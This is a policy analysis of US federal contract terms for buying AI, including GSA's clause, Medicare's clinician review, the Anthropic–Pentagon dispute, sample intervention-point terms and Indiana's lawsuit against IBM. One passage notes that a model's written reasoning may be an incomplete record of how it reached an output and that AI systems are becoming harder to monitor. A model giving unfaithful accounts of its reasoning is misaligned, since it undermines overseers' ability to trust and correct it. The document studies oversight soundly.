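GSA planned to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts from which agencies order products on terms that GSA has already negotiated. The first version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required vendors to give agencies a way to "implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". A system that reasoned in steps, looked up information or acted as an agent also had to summarise what it did between input and output. The summary had to include at least:

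- the system's intermediate actions and decision points
- which model handled the request, if the service chose among several, and why
- how the system retrieved information, with links to its sources and relevant excerpts

For the invented benefits agency, the list of sources would probably be the most useful part. A caseworker could compare it with the claimant's file and see that the LLM never opened the letter explaining a gap in earnings. But if the LLM had opened the letter and left it out of the summary, the list might wrongly reassure the caseworker.

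All three items concern traceability. GSA did not define "intervention" or list any minimum controls for it, such as a way to reject an output or pause an agent. A vendor could have argued that its product met the requirement because employees were free to ignore its output.

The draft gave agencies more power over the system as a whole. They could test it with their own benchmarks at any time, keep those benchmarks secret, and suspend its use until the vendor resolved performance problems. Vendors also had to supply, on request, the information an agency needed for the impact assessment that M-25-21 requires.

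Some of these rights would have been hard to use in an appeal. The only fixed period for keeping logs was 90 days after a security incident, and an LLM omitting a letter from a summary is not a security incident. GSA also let agencies and vendors revise some parts of the clause when placing an order, including those on data and model changes. They could not revise the human oversight paragraph, so an agency that wanted specific intervention points would have had to put them elsewhere in its order.

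### A narrower draft in June

In June, GSA limited the clause to contracts in which an LLM processes government data. The clause still included the duty to provide for human oversight.

The change matters because many of the systems that most need oversight are not LLMs. The benefits agency's fraud score, for example, could come from an ordinary statistical model. That score determines whose payment the agency holds, while the LLM only summarises the file afterwards. The clause would also have excluded Michigan's fraud system and Australia's Robodebt, which followed fixed rules.

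GSA made several other concessions to vendors. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the new draft protected trade secrets from the documentation requirements and required the government to give vendors notice and a chance to fix a breach before ending a contract for cause. GSA also backed away from a broad licence to use the vendor's system for any lawful government purpose.

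The June draft's duties still flowed down from the contractor to model developers, operators and service providers who might not be party to the main contract, as Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) point out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. Many federal vendors are integrators, which combine other companies' products into a system for the agency. An integrator can promise to summarise every intermediate step, but it usually cannot force a much larger model maker to disclose those steps. The maker may not record them, or may treat them as trade secrets.

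This objection has some merit. A contract term that no integrator can meet will either drive integrators away or lead them to make promises that nobody expects them to keep. But the agency has no contract with the model maker, so it has even less influence over that company than the integrator does. If the integrator is not responsible for obtaining the records, the agency may never get them.

GSA received more than 75 comments on its draft AI clause over the summer. The main complaints from Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies included the potential exclusion of open-source AI and the draft's "unbiased AI principles," according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

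### What survives in the final clause

*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes how the final clause kept the requirement to summarise a system's steps, with important qualifications. Under paragraph (f), the vendor must summarise the steps the system recorded along the way, its choice of models, the sources it consulted and "human-reviewer access". The last item appears to be a record of who looked at the data, not a duty for anyone to review a decision. The vendor must make the summary available through a documented software interface, with an audit trail for administrators.

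The vendor has to provide this only "to the extent" that the system performs and records those functions. If a required capability does not exist when the agency awards the contract, the vendor may use its best efforts to develop it and provide an interim means. These terms largely answer the integrators' objection, but they also give a vendor less reason to start recording steps it does not already record. An agency that needs a particular record has to find out before the award whether the product keeps it.

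GSA also acknowledges in the clause that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". Both *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) say that a model's written reasoning may be an incomplete record of how it reached an output. The list of documents the system retrieved is better evidence, because the agency can check it against the file.

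The main differences between the first and final versions are as follows:

| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | AI capabilities in general | Products in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Summary of steps | Required if the system reasons, retrieves information or acts as an agent | Required to the extent that the system performs and records those functions |
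| Suspension | Until the vendor resolves performance issues | At any time |
| Government testing | Vendor must provide the tools | Vendor must make best efforts to provide them |
| Other companies | Main vendor answers for any company that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |

Agencies gained the most in their power to suspend an LLM. They can now stop using one "at any time", according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Under the earlier wording, a vendor could have objected that there was no performance problem or that it had already solved the problem. An agency worried about an LLM's summaries no longer needs to win that argument first.

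Even with the right to suspend the LLM, the agency needs enough staff to work without it. Suppose the benefits agency had planned for three-minute reviews because caseworkers would read only the summary. If it suspended the LLM, they would have to read the whole file, and at 30 minutes per flag the agency would need 12.6 reviewers instead of 1.3. It might keep using a faulty product because it had too few reviewers to work without it. The right covers only the LLM, so the contract would need a separate term for suspending the fraud score.

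Leaving a vendor can be expensive too. If the government ends a contract for cause, the vendor is liable for the cost of shutting the system down only up to 25% of the value of the affected order. On a $4 million order, the agency would pay any shutdown costs above $1 million.

### Testing and changes to the model

Agencies may run automated tests on the LLM in the form their employees use. An integrator's instructions, search tools and filters can make a product behave differently from the underlying model, so a test on a separate version of the model would not show how the purchased service behaves. Zava would therefore try out this kind of access during a pilot.

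Before replacing a model, the vendor must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new one alongside the old for at least 30 days, or 15 days for a minor version. GSA used the same periods in March but did not define major and minor versions. The benefits agency could use this time to run both models on the same old files and count the important facts each omits. If it has not built a test set by then, it may spend most of the 30 days collecting files.

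The duty is weaker when another company controls the model's retirement. The vendor must then pass on the notice within five business days of receiving it and make best efforts to provide the replacement as soon as it is available. So an agency that buys through an integrator may have less time to test the replacement than one that buys from the model maker.

Vendors must also report a material change that degrades performance or truthfulness, increases bias or weakens safeguards. They have seven days from when they identify the change, so the agency may learn of it only after it takes effect. Suppose a model maker changes the benefits agency's LLM on 1 March, and the integrator identifies a problem on 20 March and reports it on 27 March. At 37,760 flags a year, caseworkers would have received about 2,700 summaries from the changed model by then. The agency would have to decide which of those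 cases to reopen.

When the contract ends, the vendor must permanently delete government data, including copies and backups, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. This protects claimants' privacy, but it may also destroy the evidence of how the LLM summarised their files. An agency with pending appeals would need to export those records or tell the vendor in writing to keep them.

### Who has to comply

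Under the June draft, the clause could cover a company because of its role. GSA's main response to companies further down the supply chain was to have the final clause cover subcontractors only if they handle government data, which is close to what Nvidia had asked for.

This is a reasonable dividing line for oversight as well as privacy. If a model maker runs the LLM on its own computers, it receives the claimants' data and the duties apply to it. If the integrator downloads the model and runs it, the maker doesn't receive the data, but the integrator can record the inputs and outputs. In both cases, the company that can most easily keep the records must provide them. The agency may still get no explanation of how the maker trained the model.

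The main vendor remains responsible for carrying out the clause. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (October 2026), the vendor must use best efforts to vet its subcontractors and must notify the contracting officer of a material violation within 72 hours. It can demonstrate compliance with written statements from its subcontractors and records of its checks. Those documents may satisfy an auditor without showing that the logs are complete. The agency could learn more by choosing one old case and asking the vendor for the full record of that case.

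The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including those that users accept by clicking a button. It does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. For example, if a consulting firm uses an LLM to prepare advice for an agency on whom to investigate, the agency may have no right to see how the LLM contributed.

### A policy ahead of formal rulemaking

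GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, which lets its contracting officers depart from the published acquisition regulation for a group of contracts. The clause is therefore agency policy, and GSA can rescind it without changing the regulation. Officers could use the clause immediately and had to include it in new contracts from 19 October. They may also add it to existing contracts.

GSA scheduled the clause for Refresh 34 of the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November. Formal rulemaking will include another period for public comment, but GSA had set no dates when it issued the deviation. In late November, Zava described the rulemaking as still to come. The eventual regulation may differ from the clause in contracts that agencies sign now.

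Reactions were mostly favourable. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the clause a significant improvement on the drafts (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, also saw many improvements but thought parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of the public sector.

Critics were more worried about the purpose of the government's tests. Agencies may test an LLM for accuracy and safety, but also for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she did not know what that term meant. The clause lets agencies suspend a product without ensuring that they have a good reason. An agency could do so because the product gives claimants wrong information, or because an official dislikes its answers.

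### What other model contracts add

M-25-22, OMB's memo on buying AI, leaves most contract wording to agencies. For high-impact uses, the contract has to support the minimum practices in M-25-21, and it should let the agency monitor the system's performance regularly. These terms are useful to an oversight team, but the memo does not specify any point in a decision at which an employee must approve the system's output.

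The EU's model contractual clauses for public AI purchases are more specific about what an overseer must be able to do. The 2025 edition has a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others, and public bodies can choose whether to use them. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to include oversight functions, such as a way to stop the system, and the full version lets the buyer enforce those requirements under its contract.

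The parties describe the specific oversight measures in an annex. A benefits agency could write there that no refusal takes effect until a caseworker has read the original file. If it wrote only that "appropriate staff will supervise the system", it would have the right to a stop function but no agreement about when to use it.

The EU clauses also require the supplier to help explain individual results to the people affected, including the main factors behind a result and what would have to change in the input to produce a different one. For example, a claimant might learn that the system would not have flagged the claim if it had counted two jobs as seasonal work. A claimant can challenge this explanation more easily than a list of the system's processing steps, although it is only as reliable as the method that produced it.

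Australia's model AI clauses have separate terms for buying an AI system and for buying a service whose seller uses AI. The service terms cover AI that a contractor uses only internally, which the GSA clause generally leaves out. In the consulting firm example, an agency using the Australian terms could require the firm to disclose its use of an LLM and get approval for it. For AI systems, the clauses require the seller to make human oversight and intervention possible. The agency still has to decide which of its employees will intervene and in which cases.

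The GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly state and local governments that began in San José, California, publishes free templates for buying AI. One is a fact sheet on which a vendor describes the system's purpose, training data, performance and known limits. The fact sheet may be especially useful to small governments, because a county without a data scientist can at least ask the same questions as a large city. Reviewers also need time to use this information and power to change a result, which the fact sheet does not provide.

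The contracts and templates compare as follows:

| Source | What the buyer gets | When a person must act |
|---|---|---|
| GSA clause | Recorded steps, testing and a right to suspend the LLM | The agency decides |
| M-25-22 | Monitoring and support for high-impact requirements | The agency decides |
| EU clauses, full version | Override and stop functions, with help explaining results | The parties can specify this in an annex |
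| Australian clauses | Disclosure of sellers' AI use and means of oversight | The agency decides |
| GovAI Coalition fact sheet | Information about the system before purchase | The agency decides |

This pattern makes sense because GSA writes one clause for chatbots, translation tools and agents that handle case files, and no single intervention point would suit all of them. But the ordering agency knows what the product will do. If it copies the general clause without adding to it, nobody has decided when a person must act.

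### Medicare's required clinician review

Medicare, the US public health insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, has a contract arrangement that does set such a point. Its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to last six years. Technology companies use AI to screen requests for selected treatments, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee operations.

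A doctor or clinic can request a decision before giving one of these treatments. Otherwise, it faces a review before Medicare pays. The company's software can help approve a request, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one. The doctor or clinic can resubmit a refused request with more evidence.

In Baum and Laux's terms, the clinician is in the loop for refusals. The rule also concentrates human review on the decisions most likely to harm patients. Approvals receive less human attention. A wrong approval mainly costs Medicare money, although an unnecessary operation can also injure the patient.

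The weakness is that the clinicians work for companies that receive a share of the savings from care Medicare does not pay for, adjusted for the companies' performance on quality measures. A clinician who approves a treatment that the AI recommended refusing therefore reduces their employer's potential income.

Suppose a treatment costs $10,000, and the company earns 10% of that, or $1,000, if a refusal stands. A clinician's time costs the company $150 an hour, so a ten-minute review costs $25. If the clinician spends another 50 minutes on the file and finds that the patient qualifies, the company pays a further $125 and loses the $1,000.

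Medicare can counter this incentive by auditing refusals and reducing payments to companies that make mistakes. In the same example, if audits caught one wrongful refusal in ten, the company would have to lose more than $10,000 for each one caught to make wrongful refusals unprofitable on average. Doctors' repeated requests also help, but only for patients whose doctors have time to make them.

The total saving is therefore a poor measure of whether the clinicians' review works, because Medicare saves the same amount whether a company stops a useless operation or one the patient needed. Better measures would be how long clinicians spend on each refusal, how often they reject the AI's recommendation, and how many refusals in a random sample independent clinicians reverse. If approvals after a second request are common, the first reviews may have been poor or the first requests may have lacked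 evidence, and Medicare would need to read some of the files to tell which.

### Can a vendor insist on human judgment?

In WISeR, the government required its vendors to involve a person. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to impose limits on the government. Its agreement with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, did not allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's involvement.

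The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, and gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude it from defence work. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time.

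GSA released its March draft soon after this "very public breakup", as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) describes it. The draft would have extended the Pentagon's position to civilian purchasing. Besides the licence for any lawful purpose, GSA wanted to prohibit AI systems from refusing to produce outputs because of their vendors' discretionary policies.

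That term could have let agencies remove some human checks. Suppose a vendor did not consider its LLM reliable enough to deny benefits, and built the product to stop until a caseworker entered a decision. An agency that wanted automatic denials could have argued that the stop was a discretionary policy and demanded its removal. The agency would still have had to follow M-25-21 and other law, but the vendor could not have enforced a stricter rule of its own.

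One argument for letting the government set the limits on how it uses AI is that voters and courts can hold it responsible for how it uses force or decides claims, but they have much less control over a company's usage policy. The government also knows more about its operations than a vendor does. If every vendor set its own limits, an agency with three AI products might have three different rules about when an employee must approve the same action. The Pentagon also worried that a supplier might object to a use in the middle of a military operation.

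**The case for the seller** is that it often knows best where its product fails. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. A lawful use can still exceed what a product can do safely. Companies in other industries routinely refuse to sell products for untested uses, and an agency that disagrees can buy from someone else.

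Existing law is less clear about human oversight than the phrase "all lawful purposes" suggests. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every attack, and the Pentagon can revise it. The contract language OpenAI published prohibits its system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Under a term like that, the vendor agrees to respect the buyer's rule about human judgment but does not add a rule of its own.

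The agency buying an AI system has a better claim than the vendor to decide where human judgment is mandatory, provided it does so in a public, enforceable rule. A vendor's refusal to support a use is a poor substitute for such a rule, partly because it binds only that vendor's products, and the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI within days. But this does not justify forcing a vendor to support a use it considers unsafe, or punishing it for declining, because the refusal may be the only warning an agency gets that a product does not work well enough without a person involved.

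The courts have dealt mainly with the government's retaliation. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked both the supply-chain designation and the order to stop using Anthropic's products. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered the case. Neither ruling decided whether a buyer or a seller should set the limits on autonomous weapons.

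Relations with civilian agencies have since improved. GSA retreated from the broad licence in its June draft, and on 27 October it expanded its government-wide agreement with Anthropic. Agencies can now get 40% off usage-based prices for Claude models with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). The discount does not settle whose rules apply when an agency and a vendor disagree about a use.

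When a civilian agency relies on its vendor's policy for human review, the arrangement has the same weakness as the Pentagon's with Anthropic. If the benefits agency's caseworkers read files before refusing claims only because the current vendor requires it, that protection could disappear when the agency changes vendors. Claimants would be safer if the agency itself required the review and every vendor had to support it.

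## How can a contract specify intervention points?

An agency can make a general duty, such as "The vendor shall enable human oversight", testable by specifying what must happen at one moment in one process. For example, the contract could say, "The software must not stop a payment until a caseworker has entered reasons." A tester can check this in an afternoon by submitting a flagged claim, leaving the reasons blank and seeing whether the payment stops.

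For each intervention point, the agency should settle seven things:

1. the event that triggers it
2. the role that decides, and what that person may do without asking anyone else
3. the information the person sees
4. the time allowed, or the largest caseload
5. what happens if nobody acts
6. what the vendor's system must be able to do, such as hold, override, pause, reverse or log
7. how the agency will test all this, and what the vendor owes if the test fails

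The benefits agency might specify four intervention points as follows. All the numbers are invented.

| | Flagging threshold | Stopping a payment | Automatic suspension | Vendor update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Launch, any proposed change, and once a year | The system flags a claim | The system flags over 14% of a week's claims, or staff find eight important omissions in 300 summaries | The vendor plans a change to the model, its instructions or its search tools |
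| **Who decides** | Program director | Caseworker, who can clear a flag without a supervisor's approval | The software suspends, and only the head of the oversight team can restart it | Head of the oversight team |
| **Information** | Flags, missed fraud and staff needed at three possible thresholds | Original file and main reasons for the score, then the summary | The results that passed the limit and a list of affected claims | Both versions' results on the same test files |
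| **Time or caseload** | Ten working days | 30 minutes a file, at most 14 files a day | Suspension within an hour, decision on restarting within five working days | 30 days |
| **If nobody acts** | The old threshold stays, or flagging does not start | The payment goes out on its due date | The suspension continues | The old version stays |
| **System must** | Lock the setting and log every attempt to change it | Block a stop without reasons and log each action | Stop the faulty function and send claims to the older checks | Run both versions and be able to return to the old one within a day |
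| **Test and remedy** | Other accounts try to change the setting, and the agency pays only if all fail | 299 test claims, with no acceptance if one payment stops | Simulated bad results twice a year, with a month's fee back for a failure | Weekly check of version numbers, with the vendor paying to recheck cases after an unapproved change |

### Sample terms

The following terms are illustrations in plain words, and an agency's lawyers would need to adapt them.

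The program director should not approve a threshold that produces more flags than the caseworkers can read at 30 minutes per flag. The lock also has to cover the vendor's accounts, since a vendor that hosts a service can often change its settings.

For example, a contract could allow only the program director's account to change the flagging threshold. It would require the software to block changes from all other accounts, including the vendor's, and record each attempt. Before launch, the agency would try to change the threshold from ten other accounts, and it would not pay for the system until all ten attempts failed.

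The term on payments removes the automatic hold, so a payment goes out unless a caseworker stops it. When the team falls behind, some fraudulent claims are paid before anyone reads the files. Of every 1,000 payments sent unread, about 170 will go to fraudulent claims and 830 to honest ones.

For example, a contract could set the following terms. The software may stop or delay a payment only after a caseworker has opened the original file and entered reasons. If no caseworker acts by the due date, the payment goes out. Clearing a flag must take no more steps than stopping a payment. The agency will run 299 flagged test claims in which nobody acts or the reasons are blank. If any of those payments stops, the system fails the acceptance test.

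As with the earlier samples, a test of 299 cases has about a 95% chance of revealing a fault that affects 1% of cases. The test cannot establish that caseworkers give good reasons, because the software would accept "agree with flag" from a caseworker who typed it 14 times a day. The agency therefore has to read a sample of the reasons itself.

The hardest part of specifying automatic suspension is choosing the limit. The approved threshold should flag about 9.4% of claims. A limit based on the share of claims flagged, rather than the number, will not suspend the system just because the agency is busy. The limit for summaries has to allow for chance. If 1% of summaries normally omit an important fact, a limit of four omissions in a monthly sample of 300 would cause a false alarm in about 35% of months. A limit of eight would cause one about every seven years. If the omission rate rose to 4%,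 the limit of eight would still have about a 91% chance of suspending the summaries after the first monthly sample.

For example, a contract could set two intervention points. If the system flags more than 14% of a week's claims, the software must stop flagging within one hour and send new claims to the agency's older checks. If the agency reports eight or more important omissions in a monthly sample of 300 summaries, the software must stop showing summaries within one hour. Only the head of the oversight team can restart either function.

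The agency should draw and check the sample itself, because a vendor that loses money during a suspension has a reason to find few omissions.

The update term has to work even if the vendor is an integrator that cannot stop a model maker from retiring a model. The integrator can still promise to switch off its own product.

> *Illustration:* The vendor must give the agency 30 days to test any change to the model, its instructions or its search tools. The old version stays in use until the head of the oversight team approves the new one. If the old version becomes unavailable first, the vendor must switch the function off. The vendor may install an urgent security fix at once, but must tell the agency the same day and reverse the fix if it fails the agency's test.

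This is stricter than GSA's clause, which requires only reasonable efforts. The agency also has to define failure before it sees the results. If the old version omits facts in three of 300 test files and the new one in six, the difference could easily be due to chance. A larger set, or one with more of the files that earlier versions got wrong, would make the comparison more useful.

### Where each term goes

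In May 2025, IEEE, an international association of engineers, released IEEE 3119-2025, a 177-page standard for the process of purchasing AI (IEEE, 2025). IEEE's *Process Model and Requirements Aimed at AI Procurement* presents the standard as a response to traditional government purchasing methods that no longer suit AI. According to IEEE's abstract, the standard covers defining the problem, preparing the solicitation, evaluating vendors and products, and negotiating and monitoring the contract.

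The benefits agency would choose its intervention points while defining the problem, then include them in the solicitation so that every bidder prices the same duties. If it waited until negotiation, it might already have chosen a product that cannot do what it needs. Once it has the terms, it should put each one in the part of the contract that gives it effect:

| Part of the contract | What belongs there | Example |
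|---|---|---|
| Statement of work | What the system must do at each intervention point | Block a payment stop without reasons |
| Acceptance test | Tests the system must pass before the agency pays | 299 test claims |
| Service levels | Measures that continue after launch | Suspension within one hour |
| Plan for checking contractor performance | Which employee checks what, and how often | The oversight team compares version numbers every week |
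| Flow-downs | Duties that other companies must accept | The model maker announces changes and identifies each version |
| Pricing | Payments that do not reward poor oversight | A flat annual fee and a fixed price for each retest |
| Termination | Failures that justify ending the contract, and what the vendor hands over | Repeated payment stops without reasons, and export of all logs |

An intervention point will usually appear in several of these documents. Giving each point the same number in every document makes it easier to notice gaps, such as a rule in the statement of work that no test covers.

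Pricing can undermine the other contract terms. Suppose the vendor earned $10 for each flag. The lower threshold considered in the staffing estimate adds 28,240 flags a year, so the vendor would earn another $282,400 while the agency would have to find nine more reviewers. A flat fee removes the vendor's financial incentive to lower the threshold.

Remedies need similar care because the claimant is not a party to the contract. Waters and Miller, who write about buying high-risk AI, identify automation without a remedy for citizens as a central problem. If the vendor refunds a month's fee after a fault, the money goes to the agency, and a claimant who lost a payment may get nothing. The agency could require the vendor to identify every affected claim within two working days, and the agency could commit to reopening those claims and paying what it owes.

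### What only the agency can do

A contract can require the vendor to provide working software, complete logs, notice of changes and access for testing, but the vendor cannot ensure that the agency employs enough caseworkers, gives them 30 minutes per file or acts on what they find. An agency could pay the vendor to supply the reviewers, but it would then face the same conflict of interest as Medicare in WISeR.

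The contract should also keep a staff shortage at the agency from weakening claimants' protection. If the agency takes 40 days to test an update instead of 30, the vendor's delivery date can move by ten days, but the old version should stay in use until testing is finished. Otherwise the vendor could install an untested version because the agency was late.

The agency can cost its own duties before the award by multiplying the number of times each intervention point will need a person by the time it takes. The new terms add the following work to the earlier estimate of $1.8 million a year, again at $40 an hour:

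| Work | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checking summaries | 300 a month, 30 minutes each | $72,000 a year |
| Retesting updates | Four a year, 300 files each, 10 minutes a file | $8,000 a year |
| Building the test set | 300 files, two hours each | $24,000 once |

These would bring the first year's cost to about $1.9 million. The agency should add such costs to the vendors' prices when it compares bids. Suppose vendor A charges $900,000 a year for the system in the original example, and vendor B charges $1.2 million for one that catches as much fraud but wrongly flags half as many honest claims. First reviews would cost $755,200 with A and $441,600 with B. Despite its higher price, B is therefore $13,600 cheaper overall, before counting any benefit to claimants.

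Before the contracting officer signs, the official who controls the staffing budget should confirm in writing that the posts have funding. If the posts lack funding, the agency can raise the threshold, buy fewer functions or postpone the purchase.

### Keeping the records

The agency needs records to enforce any of these terms. For each flagged claim, the audit trail should include the score, the system's version, the documents it used, the summary as the caseworker saw it, and what the caseworker opened, decided and wrote. It should also include the scores of claims that the system did not flag, or the agency will struggle to investigate missed fraud.

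Federal records law will not secure all of this. Fischer (2026), the government's acting chief records officer, sent agencies new guidance on 21 August. *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, from the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA), states that using AI does not by itself create a federal record. NARA tells agencies to consider how they used the material, including whether they relied on it for a decision, shared it or put it into an agency system.

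A fraud score that leads to a refusal will probably be a record if the agency has saved it in the claimant's file. But NARA advises that an agency has not necessarily "received" material passively stored on a vendor's platform until somebody captures it in an agency system and uses it for official purposes. If a caseworker reads a summary on the vendor's website and saves only the refusal letter, the agency may have no record of the summary. A contract can prevent this by requiring the software to copy the full audit trail into the claim file when the caseworker decides.

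The law also does little to preserve the system itself. FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* reported that commercial AI software the agency has not significantly modified is not a record it must keep. Software is a record if the agency pays a contractor to create it on its behalf. A fraud model built for the benefits agency might therefore qualify, but a standard LLM would not. To rerun a disputed summary on the model version that produced it, the agency needs a contract term that keeps that version available.

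An agency may destroy a federal record only under a schedule that NARA has approved. Some AI records may be "transitory", which agencies can destroy when they no longer need them, or "intermediary", which they can destroy after creating a later record. Qflow, a records-software company, says in its blog post *NARA's AI Records Guidance (AC 11.2026)* that the transitory category covers records needed for less than 180 days that carry no financial or legal obligation.

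An agency could mistakenly treat the LLM's summary as an intermediary step towards a refusal letter and delete the summary when it sends the letter, before the claimant can appeal. The Department of Energy (2026) has stopped letting staff keep transitory and intermediary records longer for business use, so a wrong label there could require staff to destroy evidence they wanted to keep. The benefits agency should keep the whole audit trail under the schedule for claim files, which should last at least until every appeal is over.

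Qflow reports that NARA's general records schedules do not authorise agencies to destroy data they keep solely to train or develop AI. If the vendor will train its fraud model on old claims, the agency may need its own schedule for that data before it can tell the vendor to delete it.

> *Illustration:* The software must copy the complete audit trail into the claim file when a caseworker makes a decision. Twice a year, the agency will choose 20 old claims, and the vendor must help it reconstruct each decision within two working days. When the contract ends, the vendor may not delete the agency's data until the agency confirms in writing that it has a readable copy.

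### What happened when Indiana sued IBM

Indiana's dispute with IBM is a rare test of such terms in court. In December 2006, the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to modernise its welfare system. People would apply online or through call centres instead of meeting a caseworker. The state kept final decisions on eligibility, but about 1,500 state employees moved to IBM's subcontractors. Calls went unanswered and applications were delayed from the start of the pilot. Indiana ended the contract in October 2009, when the new system covered 59 of the state's 92 counties.

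The contract ran to more than 160 pages plus attachments but left some of what mattered most unmeasured. Its measures of processing accuracy would have applied only once the system reached every county, which never happened. *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (Judge Vaidik, 2014) describes IBM's reply to a list of 36 problems that the state sent in March 2009. IBM said that 21 matched no performance measure and six concerned standards not yet in effect, which left only nine covered by a measure in force.

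Timeliness measures were in force, and IBM consistently missed them. But the payments for missing them were only $500 to $5,000, compared with $150,000 to $350,000 for missing major rollout milestones. The trial judge took the small payments as a sign that the parties had not considered timeliness especially important. He also ruled that IBM had met its obligation by paying.

The courts took years to reach a different result:

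| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2010 | Indiana and IBM sue each other |
| July 2012 | After a six-week trial with 92 witnesses, the judge finds no material breach, and awards to IBM total $62.7 million |
| February 2014 | An appeals court finds a material breach |
| March 2016 | The Indiana Supreme Court agrees, for different reasons |
| August 2017 | A new trial judge sets Indiana's damages at $128 million, or $78.2 million after subtracting what the state owes IBM |
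| June 2019 | The Indiana Supreme Court upholds the award |

A material breach is one serious enough to justify ending a contract for cause. In *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation*, Justice David (2016) wrote for the court that when a contract sets its own test for material breach, that test governs. Indiana's contract let the state terminate for a series of smaller failures that were material together, even if IBM paid the fixed sums. IBM could not use the recession or floods as an excuse because it had not followed the contract's procedures for requesting a change or giving notice.

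The contract's broad goals, such as accurate and timely decisions, were much less useful because another term prevented them from expanding IBM's duties. They mattered to the court mainly because the parties had made IBM's efforts to achieve them one of eight performance standards. A general promise to support human oversight could have the same weakness.

The benefits agency can avoid several of Indiana's problems. It should apply its oversight terms from the first live claim, including during a pilot. It should also list the failures that count as material, such as a second unapproved update within a year, and keep its right to end the contract even when the vendor pays for a failure. HR Insider's *Service Performance Remedies in Outsourcing Agreements* advises customers to measure what determines success and not to accept payments for service failures as the only remedy. The Indiana ruling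 does not bind courts that apply federal contract law, so a federal agency would need advice on its termination rights.

Indiana won but did not recover all of its costs. The state had to pay IBM $40 million for taking over subcontracts and $9.5 million for equipment. KSL's *Judge* reported that most of what IBM owed came from the state's new deals with subcontractors, which received fixed amounts instead of IBM's incentive-based payments. Indiana also sought $36.5 million for the salaries of 98 new employees, but the courts refused. An agency that has to hire extra staff to make a vendor's system work should not assume that it can recover their salaries from the vendor.

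Ten years after the state ended the contract, the Indiana Supreme Court was still correcting the date from which interest ran, in its *Amended Order* (October 2019). Courts rarely decide claims of material breach like this one, according to JD Supra. A court victory years later is of little use to someone who needs food assistance this month. The most useful terms are therefore those that work without a judge, such as a payment that goes out by default, a suspension that the agency controls, or an acceptance test that the vendor must pass before it gets paid.

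### Are detailed terms worth the cost?

Detailed terms may raise prices and drive vendors away. In a partial dissent in *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (2019), Justice Slaughter similarly predicted that vendors would avoid state work or charge more to cover the risk. But he was objecting to IBM's liability for the cost of a different, more expensive system that he believed the contract did not require. Vendors can price a clear duty more easily than an unknown one, so his argument supports precise terms as much as it opposes burdensome ones.

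An agency can find out what precise duties cost by asking bidders to price each intervention point separately. Suppose a vendor quotes $60,000 a year to keep the old version available during tests. Rechecking the 2,700 cases in the earlier example of an unnoticed model change, at 30 minutes each, would cost $54,000. On staff costs alone, the term would be worth buying only if it prevented slightly more than one such incident a year. The harm to claimants could justify buying it even if it prevented fewer, but the agency should make that judgment openly.

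Some vendors will decline to bid, and small companies may find the logging and testing duties hardest to meet. The agency can publish draft terms before the solicitation and ask vendors which ones they cannot meet. It can also specify the result and let vendors choose the method. For example, the contract can require that a payment continue until a caseworker acts, without requiring a particular kind of database. The agency is better off without bids for products that cannot do this.

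The objection that terms date quickly is strongest for numbers and technical details. In two years, a limit of eight omissions may be far too generous, and the vendor may have replaced its LLM with an AI agent. Changing a contract can also be expensive. Indiana repeatedly expanded IBM's work, which added $178 million to the price. The benefits agency could put its limits, sample sizes and test files in an annex that it may revise every six months, within an agreed range, at no extra charge.

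The main terms will last longer if they refer to what happens to the claimant rather than how the technology works. For example, a rule for "fraud scores above 70" becomes useless when the vendor changes its scoring, but a rule for "any action that stops or delays a payment" would still apply even if an AI agent took that action without producing a score.

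## Could agencies share the capacity for oversight?

Agencies could share much of the technical and contract work, but little of the case-level review that occupies most oversight staff at a large agency. Of the 30 people in the staffing estimate for the benefits agency, three monitor data, testing and the vendor, and a central body could take over much of their work. The other 27 read claimants' files, train to do so or cover busy months.

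A small agency would gain more from sharing. At the same error rates, a county with 2,000 claims a year would need about a tenth of one person's time for reviews and appeals. But it would still have to test the system and check each update, which could easily take longer than the reviews. Ten counties with the same product could do much of that work once for all of them.

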